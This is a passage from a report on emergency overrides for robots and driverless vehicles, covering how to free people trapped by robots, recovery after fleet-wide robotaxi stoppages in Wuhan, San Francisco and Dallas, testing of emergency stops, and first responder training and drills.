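Freeing someone therefore usually takes two people:

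1. Leave the emergency stop pressed, and have somebody keep others away from the controls.
2. Support the arm from below, with a strap or a prop if it is heavy.
3. Release one joint at a time. On an arm bolted to the floor, start with the base joint if turning it would free the person, because the arm then swings sideways without dropping.
4. Move the arm away from the person, then let the brake come back on before letting go.

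A gripper may need a separate release, because many grippers keep their hold when the power fails. A trained operator could also drive the arm back under its own power, but moving it the wrong way would crush the person harder.

The requirement may not apply to a humanoid robot in a shop. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, points out that ISO 10218 focuses on industrial robots and is organised largely around robot cells. He runs a company that sells robot-safety software, so he has a commercial interest in newer rules, but he describes the standard's scope fairly.

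A humanoid robot's stop command can make it harder to free someone caught in the robot. UBTECH's "C" button stiffens every joint, so a finger caught in the elbow stays there. The button on the robot's back may loosen the joints by cutting the power, but the robot could then collapse onto the person it has caught. According to the University of Melbourne's *operation basics*, a robot dog's stop command disengages its motors, so the dog could drop onto a trapped hand.

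Helpers should hold a humanoid up before they cut its power. UBTECH forbids one person from moving its robot by hand and requires a transfer device, which a family is unlikely to own. The R1 has a handle behind its shoulders that the operator must hold during start-up, and a helper could use it to take some of the robot's weight. Makers could help more by fitting a release that loosens only the arms while the legs keep the robot standing.

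Freeing someone trapped by a wheeled carrier is simpler, because the carrier usually only has to roll back the way it came. Its brakes must be released first, though, which can be dangerous on a ramp. The SLAMTEC robot weighs 98 kg with its full 30 kg load, so on a 1-in-12 ramp somebody has to hold it with a force of about 80 newtons to keep it from rolling. Robomart tells emergency crews to secure the wheels of its RM5, a driverless delivery vehicle, before they switch on its relocation mode, because that mode releases the brakes.

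Omron's *LD-250 Platform User's Guide* allows only qualified people to release the brakes and push the carrier by hand. This restriction prevents accidents in ordinary use, but a hospital ward may have nobody qualified on duty at 3 a.m. if a patient's foot gets caught under a wheel. The hospital should train at least one person on every shift to release the brakes, and post short instructions next to the control for anyone who has to act before that person arrives.

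## Recovering many stopped vehicles at once

Robotaxi companies have largely prepared for cars that get stuck one at a time. A remote employee advises the car, and if that fails, somebody drives or tows it away. A small team can handle this work if cars get stuck independently. For example, if each of 1,000 cars gets stuck once every 100 hours and needs half an hour of help, an average of five cars are stuck at any moment, and more than 15 are stuck less than 0.01% of the time.

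But cars in a fleet don't get stuck independently, because they share software, maps, mobile networks and remote staff. Tech Brew explains that their routing, navigation and remote assistance also run on a centralised cloud, so one fault there can stop many cars at once. Those cars then all need help from a team staffed to help only a few at a time.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan on a Tuesday evening. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). They later said that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 cars and that nobody was hurt, according to an Associated Press report in Courthouse News, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The police called their finding on the cause preliminary.

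The total may have been higher, because an officer quoted by Financial News (2026) said around 100 robotaxis lost their signals simultaneously "in our jurisdiction", which may not have covered the whole city. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, but nobody seems to have published a count of these collisions.

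Most of the other details come from passengers. A man who gave his name as Luka told Bloomberg that his car stopped on an expressway and that it took him more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay inside. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to safety. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he was in the car for nearly two hours. A student told Wired that she also waited 30 minutes to reach a person, and that help never came.

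Passengers gave conflicting accounts of the SOS buttons. Some told reporters that the buttons didn't work, but one passenger pressed a button and was told that staff were on their way. Another, Lu Guanggu, said his car left the main carriageway of an elevated ring road only after the SOS system responded. All of these accounts could be true, because a working button may get no response when the support team is overloaded.

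The police said passengers could get out safely, but the officer quoted by Financial News said they could not. The same report says the emergency button unlocks the doors, but many passengers thought it too dangerous to step out among moving vehicles. At least some of the people described as trapped could therefore have opened a door, but had nowhere safe to go.

Apollo Go's support seems to have treated the stoppage as separate breakdowns. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. A customer service employee told City News Service that the company could look into the problem only with a vehicle number, and claimed not to know of a wider fault (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

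The cause remains unknown. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the failure was probably in the link between the cars and the company's servers rather than in the driving software. The officer's remark about signals supports this, as does an automated message in Lu's car that gave a "network issue" as the cause. But a message on another car's screen attributed the problem to the driving system, and such messages may be generic. Baidu had not commented on the cause four weeks later.

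If Zhu is right, the cars behaved like a robot that stops when it loses its heartbeat signal. Stopping is a sensible default in a warehouse but a poor one in the fast lane of a ring road. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car eventually did, which suggests it could still drive and was waiting for an instruction.

In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting pilot projects or expanding to more cities. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing the same sources, reported that Baidu's Wuhan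 service was also suspended during the investigation. Halting permits limits how many cars a future fault could stop, but does not address the cars already on the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

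The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. For the first few hours they had little trouble, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo gave two reasons for not acting sooner. Its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, and the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, because the cars had handled dark traffic signals all afternoon.

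Mobile networks also failed in the power cut, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its account, Waymo blames the backlog of requests and doesn't say how many cars lost their connection, so it is hard to tell how much the network failures contributed.

Between noon and 11 p.m. that day, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area, fewer than the 1,500-plus robotaxis that SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says stalled. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help, or about two per car. That total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and more than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

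People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, though some of these cars were parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two that first responders had moved. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told the hearing that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company. Waymo's cars should record each switch to manual mode, so its count of cars that responders drove away is probably close to correct. That count would not include the time responders spent on hold or directing traffic around a stopped car.

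A few badly placed cars caused the harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed its hotline responses. A hotline with its own staff would have kept working during the surge.

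Waymo has since made several changes:

- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there know why the signals are dark and ask fewer questions.
- An alert warns the company when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.
- The company has trained its hotline dispatchers further and introduced a triage system that ranks problems by urgency.

These changes address the causes that Waymo identified, but none of them adds staff. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say when the company would increase its capacity or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Waymo also refused at first to publish the number of stops, which its lawyer called confidential, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later.

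### How long the queue takes to clear

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. If each response takes three minutes, 70 agents can handle 1,400 requests an hour, enough for each car to send one about every two hours.

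Nobody outside the companies knows how close they usually are to that limit. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven American companies to ask how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo's fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August 2026 (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). If 70 agents are still on duty, there are now about 57 cars per agent.

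Suppose 1,000 cars stop at the same moment and each sends one request that takes an agent three minutes to answer. These numbers are hypothetical, but the figure of 70 agents used here is Waymo's. The agents would clear about 23 requests a minute, so the last car would get its answer after about 43 minutes, and the average wait would be about 21 minutes.

Suppose also that 60 of the cars can't restart and need a crew on site. If each takes 30 minutes, including travel, ten crews need three hours. Doubling the number of remote agents would save about 21 minutes on answering questions but would barely shorten the crews' three hours.

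A real queue could easily be slower. If 28 of the 70 agents are busy with cars in other cities, the remaining 42 need 71 minutes to answer the 1,000 requests. If, after each answer, half of the cars stop again at the next dark signal and send another request, the 1,000 requests become 2,000 (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on). Together, these two changes raise the total to nearly two and a half hours.

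The order in which agents answer requests matters as much as the total. If they take requests as they arrive, a car that blocks an ambulance waits 21 minutes on average, like any other. If they answer the 50 most obstructive cars first, those cars all get an answer within three minutes, and the others wait only about two minutes longer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspected that poor triage had made the December delays worse, though he called this speculation. Triage requires knowing which cars are in the way. The cars may detect a siren, but a dispatcher with a list of blocked streets would often know sooner.

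### After the fireworks on 4 July 2026

Several news reports say that Waymo's cars stood in gridlock after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, and the evidence is good. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that Waymo said some of its cars' batteries had died in heavy traffic, and that several cars were towed.

The number of cars is less certain. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) describes more than 30 stuck in the only parking area for the show. Alvarez's *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock* (2026) reports over a dozen that seemed disabled, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) says dozens stalled. These counts probably overlap and don't all measure the same thing. Small, citing The New York Times, adds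 that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours.

It is also unclear how much of the jam the robotaxis caused. In a letter to the state, Mayor Lurie wrote that they had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. But more than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront, and the city faced criticism for its own crowd planning, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. Traffic would probably have jammed without any robotaxis, though cars that people can't direct onto a verge would make it worse.

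Waymo's changes after the power cut would have done little here, because the traffic lights were not the problem. Remote staff also cannot move a car with a flat battery. Suppose a stationary robotaxi uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If it enters the jam with 10 kilowatt-hours left, it runs flat after three hours and 20 minutes, and the tow truck then has to get through the same jam. A company could avoid this by sending only well-charged cars to a large event and calling them back while traffic is still moving.

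### Reducing the number of cars that need help

The table shows five remedies applied, one at a time, to the hypothetical case of 1,000 stopped cars. All the figures are assumptions except Waymo's 70 agents.

| Remedy | Result | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Four cars in five decide for themselves | 200 requests, cleared in 9 minutes instead of 43 | The software makes the same mistake in every car |
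| Another 230 agents log on after 15 minutes | Requests cleared in 22 minutes | The cars have lost their link |
| Software updates go to 5% of cars at a time | A faulty update stops 50 cars, all answered within 3 minutes | An update did not cause the fault |
| 30 local crews instead of ten | 60 cars recovered in one hour instead of three | The crews are stuck in traffic |
| A message clears half the cars from the area beforehand | 500 requests, cleared in 21 minutes | The message comes too late or is wrong |

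Letting the cars decide more on their own does the most to reduce a surge of questions to remote agents, and it still works when the network is down. It removes a human check, but remote agents make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. It is reasonable to let the cars proceed on their own at a dark traffic signal, which they already handle well. It still makes sense for them to ask a remote agent about an unfamiliar scene with police and downed wires.

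Keeping spare staff on standby is expensive. Clearing 1,000 requests in ten minutes would take 300 agents, 230 more than Waymo has on duty. Staffing those extra seats around the clock would take nearly 1,000 employees working 40 hours a week. Trained employees who normally do other work and log on in an emergency would be far cheaper. However, extra general agents would not shorten the wait for a stopped vehicle to be moved, because only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team can do that, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

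A company can stagger its software updates by sending a new version to a few cars and watching them for a day or so before sending it to more. This costs little and protects well against a faulty update, but it delays urgent safety fixes for the rest of the fleet. The company should stagger changes to its servers and maps too. It could also run two separate server systems with half the cars on each, so that half the fleet keeps working if one system fails. It is unclear whether staggering would have helped in Wuhan, because Baidu has not disclosed whether a change preceded the stoppage.

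Only local crews can recover a car that can't drive at all. They save the most time by starting with the cars that block others. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that one confused car at the head of a line can turn all those behind it into "paperweights" and block the road. If the 60 cars stand in ten lines of six and only the first in each line needs a crew, ten crews can free them all in 30 minutes. Smith points out that a company can miss that one car is blocking others if its remote assistance treats every car as independent.

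The company or its contractors should provide the recovery crews, since police and firefighters are busiest during the events that stop many cars. The crews need to be stationed on different sides of the city beforehand, because a traffic jam could block crews coming from a single depot. A van with a portable charger may get cars with flat batteries moving without a tow truck.

### Telling a whole fleet to leave

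During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Telling the whole fleet to park reduces the number of cars that can get stuck and takes one decision instead of hundreds. Returning them in waves helps prevent another jam, which can form if they all leave together. If 800 cars leave an area by four streets that can each take five extra cars a minute, the last one gets out after 40 minutes.

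The timing of the message matters even more. On 4 July, a message sent in the afternoon could have kept the cars away from the waterfront, but once the crowd had filled the streets, the cars had nowhere to go. A company should decide in advance what will trigger the message, such as a set number of unanswered requests, so that nobody has to weigh lost fares against a growing queue. On 20 December, such a rule might have stopped the service soon after 5 p.m. instead of nearly an hour later.

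The city also needs a quick way to request the message. Carroll said the mayor reached Waymo's executives "pretty immediately" while her dispatchers waited on hold. A direct channel that let dispatchers mark an area on a map for the company's cars to avoid would be better than relying on the mayor to call. California law now sets a time limit for such requests.

But a command that reaches every car is also a shared weak point. If an employee marks the wrong area, a fault resends an old message, or an attacker forges a new one, the whole fleet responds. A false order to leave a district would mostly cause expense and inconvenience, but a false order to stop at once could leave cars standing in fast lanes in every city the company serves, as happened in Wuhan.

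To limit this damage, the system should accept only signed messages, limit each one to a single area and let it expire after an hour or two. It should instruct the cars to leave or park, and let each car's software determine how to do so safely. A second employee could approve any message that covers more than one district, which might take a minute but would catch many mistakes. The system could also send the message to one car in 20 and wait 30 seconds to check that those cars behave as expected before sending it to the rest.

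None of this works for cars that have lost their link, as the cars in Wuhan may have done. They need instructions stored on board, such as a list of places to park if they receive no signal from the company for a minute. The list should differ from car to car, because if 40 cars all head for the same ten-space lay-by, 30 of them will end up queuing in the road.

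## Testing the override and rehearsing its use

A robotaxi's stop button, door release and stored list of emergency parking places may go unused for years. Any of them can fail in that time without anyone noticing, and a firefighter who has not needed the cut loop can forget where it is. The only way to find these problems before an emergency is to run tests and drills.

### Stopping distance in the worst conditions

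A maker that tests the stop with an empty machine on a level floor will underestimate the distance needed with a load or on a downhill ramp. Suppose a warehouse carrier weighs 500 kg empty, and its spring brakes apply a steady 1,500 newtons. The same force has to stop the carrier when it is full, and on a downhill ramp gravity counteracts part of that force. The table gives the stopping distance from 1.5 m/s once the brakes have engaged.

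| Condition | Deceleration | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, level floor | 3.0 m/s² | 0.4 m |
| 1,000 kg load, level floor | 1.0 m/s² | 1.1 m |
| 1,000 kg load, 5% downhill | 0.51 m/s² | 2.2 m |
| The same, with brakes 20% weaker from heat | 0.31 m/s² | 3.6 m |

Hot brakes increase the loaded carrier's stopping distance by only a quarter on level ground, but by almost two thirds on the ramp. The carrier needs nearly ten times the distance to stop in the worst of these conditions as in the easiest. When full, it would not stop at all on a ramp slightly steeper than 10%, even with cool brakes.

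The tester should start the clock when a finger touches the button, because relays, radio links and brakes all take time to respond. A camera beside the track helps check the carrier's wheel sensor, which reads zero if the wheels lock and slide on a wet floor. After perhaps ten stops in each condition, planning around the longest stopping distance, plus a margin, is safer than using the average. New tyres, brake pads or software can change the result, so the maker should measure again after replacing any of them.

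### Causing faults on purpose

Those measurements assume that everything works. Engineers can find out what happens when something doesn't by injecting faults, which means causing them deliberately and watching the response. For a carrier that is safest standing still, the list might look like this:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | Switch off the transmitter or drive out of range | The carrier stops within its heartbeat limit |
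| Flat battery in a radio stop | Take the battery out while the carrier is moving | The carrier stops within its heartbeat limit |
| Lost power on board | Disconnect the low-voltage supply at walking pace | The brakes engage by themselves |
| Welded contact | Bridge one of the two contactors with a wire | The other contactor cuts the power, and the relay blocks the next start |
| Frozen computer | Halt the processor while it is commanding movement | The stop button still cuts the power |
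| Chafed button wires | Join the button's two circuits | The relay detects the fault and stops the carrier |

For a robotaxi, the low-voltage test should also include the doors, since passengers and crews need to open them without power.

Causing the real fault is a better test than simulating it. If an engineer clicks "disconnect" on a screen, the software may close the link in an orderly way, which a real failure never does. The research robot that drove out of radio range and kept carrying out its last command showed this fault only because it really lost the signal. Similarly, bridging the single relay in OpenPodcar2, the converted mobility scooter, would show that neither of its two stops could then cut the motor's power.

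These tests can injure the tester if the stop fails. The carrier should first run with its driven wheels off the floor, then at low speed in an empty area, while the tester holds a separate power cutoff.

### Why a rarely used stop can fail unseen

A fault in the ordinary brakes shows up the next time the machine slows down, but a stop contact that has welded shut does not affect daily work, so nobody discovers it until someone presses the button in a test or an emergency.

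Suppose hidden failures of this kind happen at random, once in a million hours on average, and that every test finds them and leads to a repair. A failure between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the chance that the stop has failed at any moment is about rate × interval ÷ 2. With a year (8,760 hours) between tests, this is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044. With a month (730 hours), it falls to about 0.0004. A fleet of 1,000 machines would therefore have four or five failed stops at any moment with yearly testing, and usually none with monthly testing.

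Few tests find every failure, though. A monthly press on an empty carrier won't reveal a worn brake that can no longer stop a full load. If the monthly press misses one failure in ten, and nobody does a fuller test in the machine's ten-year life, the missed failures alone bring the average probability back up to 0.0044. The monthly press is then no better than one thorough test a year. Doing both lowers the average to about 0.0008.

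Testers can also introduce faults. If somebody forgets to remove a bridging wire, the stop will not work until the next test. If this happens in one test in 5,000, it adds 0.0002 to the average probability that the stop fails when needed, however often the tests take place. Testing every week instead of every month therefore helps less than the formula suggests. A second person can catch the mistake with little effort by counting the wires after each test.

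A robot that docks to charge can check part of its emergency stop every day by opening each contactor in turn and confirming that the motor has lost power. Someone still has to press the button periodically, because the robot can't detect a button jammed by packing tape.

### What 300 successes prove

Frequent tests find failures sooner, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the design is. A stop that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of working 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 successes in 300 tests rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. If the stop fails once in 300 tests, the limit rises to nearly 1.6%.

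When there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 successes in a row, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each. A good safety circuit fails far less often than that, too rarely to measure by pressing its button, so engineers calculate its failure rate from those of its parts.

The 300 presses also have to cover the conditions that matter, because presses on a dry, level floor with a full battery are weak evidence of how the stop works on a wet ramp. A tester who divides them among six conditions has only 50 for each, and 50 successes rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The count has to restart after any software update that affects the stop.

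### Tests with people who have never seen the machine

A stop control that passes all these tests may still be no use to someone unfamiliar with the vehicle. Researchers can test whether such people find and use a control without needing a real emergency. For example, they could invite people to sit in a parked robotaxi and rate its seats, then switch off the cabin lights and ask them to get out. A tester outside can open the door if somebody panics.

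The participants should be people who have never used the vehicle, not the company's employees, who know where the release is. They should include older people, wheelchair users and people who can't read the language on the labels. Participants should pass only if they get out within the time the danger allows, so someone who opens the door after 40 seconds fails if smoke would have filled the cabin in 20.

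Emergency crews need a separate test. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* cites an NBC News interview with Matthew McElearney, an Austin fire captain, who worried that the touchscreen might not respond to a firefighter with gloves or sweaty, dirty hands, and that it might be cracked or have no power. Tesla could test all of these conditions in an afternoon with a few firefighters and a spare screen.

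Gloves, darkness, noise and lost power can occur in 16 combinations, and each person can be tested as a novice only once, so testing 20 new people on each combination would require 320 people. Starting with all four conditions at once requires fewer people. If nearly everybody succeeds, the easier combinations need little testing. If many fail, the researchers can remove one condition at a time to find out which one matters.

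Tests with small groups are good at exposing common problems but poor at showing that none remain. If 30% of people fail because the release cable is hidden, a group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. But if 20 out of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 86%, because at that rate all 20 would succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Of 100 passengers who needed the release in a real emergency, 14 might fail to use it.

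The same caution applies to comparing designs. Suppose 18 of 20 people can work one door handle and 14 of 20 can work another. If the two handles were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in four. A maker should run a larger test before paying to replace every handle, but it might reasonably choose the first handle for a new model, where doing so adds no cost.

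### What TÜV SÜD checked

A company that tests its own controls and training has an interest in good results, so some companies bring in outside reviewers. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed its first responder programme and found it consistent with industry standards. TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that Waymo's cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes.

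TÜV SÜD measured the programme against a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2024), which covers direct, indirect and informational contact between emergency crews and driverless vehicles and includes a checklist. Waymo's head of safety best practices said in the announcement that the company had spent years informing industry best practices, so Waymo may have helped shape the standard it met. Its involvement wouldn't make the standard wrong, since operators know their vehicles best, but companies are unlikely to write requirements they expect to fail.

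The announcement doesn't give the number of trials, success rates or times. It also doesn't mention any test of an unanswered hotline, a car without power, dozens of cars needing help at once, or how well crews remember their training a year later. TÜV SÜD may have looked at some of these, but it doesn't appear to have published its report. Success on a closed course also didn't prevent problems in Austin in 2026, where crews used hand signals for several minutes before calling Waymo's staff.

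Waymo (2025) describes separate TÜV SÜD audits of its remote assistance and of how it manages its safety case, the documented argument that its cars are safe. For the remote assistance audit, the auditors watched operations on site for several days and concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed industry guidance. About a month after Waymo announced the audits, the San Francisco power cut produced far more requests than its staff could answer promptly.

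The auditors' conclusion may still have been correct, because a visit on ordinary days shows how staff handle an ordinary workload. To test how the team would handle a power cut, an auditor would send it simulated requests at ten times the usual rate and measure how long the most urgent ones waited. The test should use extra staff or a separate copy of the system, because real cars still need help while it runs.

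### An online course and a car to practise on

Waymo said in 2024 that it had trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies. It has since raised its count to more than 35,000 people trained in person, at over 150 agencies. These figures measure attendance, not how many of those people could immobilise a car today.

The company also offers an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices. According to GHSA (2025), the course is free and self-paced. One module introduces the cars and explains how they respond to emergency crews. Another teaches how to approach a car, and the last covers freeing passengers and disconnecting the battery. Anyone who passes a quiz at the end can download a certificate.

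An online course can reach night-shift crews, rural fire stations and tow-truck drivers at almost no extra cost. It works well for facts people only need to recognise, such as the hotline number and the QR code on the front side windows, which Smart Cities Dive describes as a direct way to contact Waymo. But a firefighter who picks the right cable in a quiz may not find it under a trim panel in the dark. GHSA presents the course as a supplement to Waymo's hands-on training.

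*Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) describes a hands-on session that Tesla ran for Austin's fire department. The session covered sawing through the car's door hinges and moving the car. Hands-on practice builds skills that a course can't and lets crews find problems with the vehicle. McElearney said he was still unsure how well the training would work in the field.

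Hands-on sessions require a car, an instructor and a crew taken off duty. A department with 1,200 firefighters would need 100 sessions of 12 people each to train everyone. If it trained only a quarter of them, chosen at random, a crew of four would include a trained member just 68% of the time. Training one person from every crew takes the same number of sessions and covers every crew, at least until somebody is ill or changes shift. Everyone else can take the online course.

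### How Texas wrote its procedures

Training also depends on having the right procedure to teach. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025) recommends steps for 19 situations, such as a traffic stop, a battery fire and an unconscious passenger. The guide draws these steps from operators' interaction plans, laws and regulations, road-engineering manuals, and emergency services' existing training manuals and standard procedures. Where existing practice didn't deal with driverless vehicles, it adds new steps, printed in blue.

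*First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-month project behind the guide. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the field and compared policies. In April 2024 it held a summit where Cruise and Waymo demonstrated their vehicles, and it surveyed the attendees. The team's report lists validation as a further opportunity for putting the work into practice, which suggests that nobody had yet timed crews following the steps.

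Building on existing procedures was sensible, because firefighters under stress fall back on what they already know. But a mistake in an operator's plan can end up in the guide, and interviews may not reveal it. The white paper that the US Justice Department's COPS Office published with two partners in 2025 has the same limitation. It drew on a survey of 378 police officers and other responders, as well as focus groups and interviews. Responders can describe their concerns, but they can't recall how long it takes to reach a cable they have never touched.

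Such guides also go out of date quickly. The Texas guide says that operators there don't have to produce interaction plans, which is no longer true. The companion booklet, Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Texas Automated Vehicle Recognition Guide for First Responders* (2025), has no entry for Tesla, whose robotaxis now run in Austin. Not every operator checked its own entry, and the booklet says "unknown" where the researchers couldn't find out how to tell that a vehicle's automation is off. Officers need to know before an emergency which vehicles lack this information.

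The guide advises cities to ask each operator for training, give dispatchers the operator's emergency numbers, and consider keeping a log of incidents to discuss with the operator. Cities could also base rehearsals on the log. The 19 situations don't include a whole fleet stopping at once, which happened in San Francisco and Wuhan after the project ended, so a city should add that one.

### Three and a half minutes in Dallas

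On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas killed three people, according to KRLD's *Dallas deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks*. As fire engines approached, Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo sideways in the street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body-camera video of Banda telling the car several times to go forward and reaching in to grab the steering wheel. More than 30 seconds after he was connected to a Waymo employee, the employee said the system seemed to have an issue, then asked for his agency and badge number. Banda eventually drove the car out of the way. The episode lasted about three and a half minutes.

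Waymo said the car was completing a three-point turn and that other vehicles passed unimpeded. In FOX 4's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, Banda said another engine was coming down the street with hoses when Waymo released the car to him. Both accounts may be right, because a gap wide enough for a car can be too narrow for a fire engine.

*A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, on the motoring website Guessing Headlights, presents the case as a failure of training. It reports that this was Banda's first encounter with a driverless car and that he didn't know how to handle it. The written reports from KERA News and FOX 4 don't include this, so the claim relies on that one website. Banda's first actions fit the claim, but a trained officer in a hurry might also have shouted at the car.

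The timing suggests that Waymo caused more of the delay than Banda, and that its staff needed rehearsal at least as much as he did. According to Guessing Headlights, Banda waited over a minute for somebody to answer, and another two minutes and eight seconds passed before he had control. If so, his false starts account for only about 20 seconds of the three and a half minutes. With training, he might have called the hotline for responders, where somebody might have answered sooner than on the rider-support button he pressed. He might also have had his badge number ready, but training wouldn't have fixed the car's apparent fault.

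In Austin that March, an officer moved a Waymo within two minutes of arriving, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). Dallas Weekly quotes an Austin ambulance captain saying the city's responders train for stopped driverless vehicles. Training may explain part of the difference, but one case in each city isn't enough to show that, and the car in Austin doesn't seem to have had the same fault.

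KSAT also reports that Waymo had deployed its cars in Dallas only the week before the Austin shooting, so the service was about three months old when Banda encountered one of the cars. GHSA says that Waymo trains local fire, police and ambulance organisations well before it opens a service to the public. Banda works for a county constable's office, and it isn't clear whether Waymo had trained that office. A city's training list should include constables, sheriffs, campus police and crews from neighbouring counties, since any of them may arrive first.

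### How quickly the skill fades

Trained crews will forget some of what they learned, because most will rarely encounter a stalled robotaxi. Similarly, people who learn chest compressions often do them noticeably worse within three to six months if they don't practise. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how quickly the skill of immobilising a driverless car fades.

Suppose that each month, one in ten of the trained firefighters who still know the procedure forgets an essential step. After a year without practice, 0.9¹², or 28%, still know the whole procedure. If they all rehearse every three months, 73% know it just before the next session, and the average over time is 86%, compared with 57% over a year without practice. Like a welded contact, a forgotten step stays hidden until the procedure fails or is tested, so more frequent tests reveal it sooner. At the same rate of forgetting,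 only about one in ten of the people Waymo had trained by December 2024 would still know the procedure, unless they have practised since.

Reading instructions may not teach people the skill in the first place. In the phantom-braking experiment, most people who had received manual-style information still failed to override the brakes. No group in the experiment practised, so it can't show how much more a drill would have helped.

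A fire department could test whether hands-on practice works better than reading the guide by randomly assigning 60 volunteers, half to each method, for the same amount of time. Six months later, it would time all of them on a real vehicle. Suppose 27 of the 30 who practised on a car succeeded, but only 18 of the 30 who read the guide did. If practice made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 50. The department could use the result to decide whether the hands-on sessions were worth their cost and how soon to repeat them.

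### A rehearsal in which nobody answers the phone

Most training presumably takes place with the company's instructor standing beside the car, so the crew never finds out what to do when the company can't be reached. Waymo's hotline was slow to answer during the San Francisco power cut, so a rehearsal should include a dead phone line. A rehearsal for Waymo's Jaguar could run as follows:

1. The instructor parks the car across a road at a training ground and puts a dummy on the back seat. The crew hears only that there is a fire beyond the car and that somebody may be inside it.
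2. By arrangement with Waymo, nobody answers calls about this car for the first ten minutes, either on the hotline or through the car's own voice link. The line stays open for real emergencies.
3. The crew opens a door and wedges it, chocks the wheels and removes the dummy. Somebody has to decide when to stop waiting for an answer and drag the car clear. The crew then takes the chocks out, attaches a winch and does so.
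4. In a second run, a Waymo employee answers, asks for identification and authorises manual mode, and a firefighter drives the car away.

Dragging will probably damage the tyres or the driveline, so the company should supply an old car for it. The instructor should also warn the dispatch centre, which may otherwise send a second crew if someone sees the exercise and calls it in.

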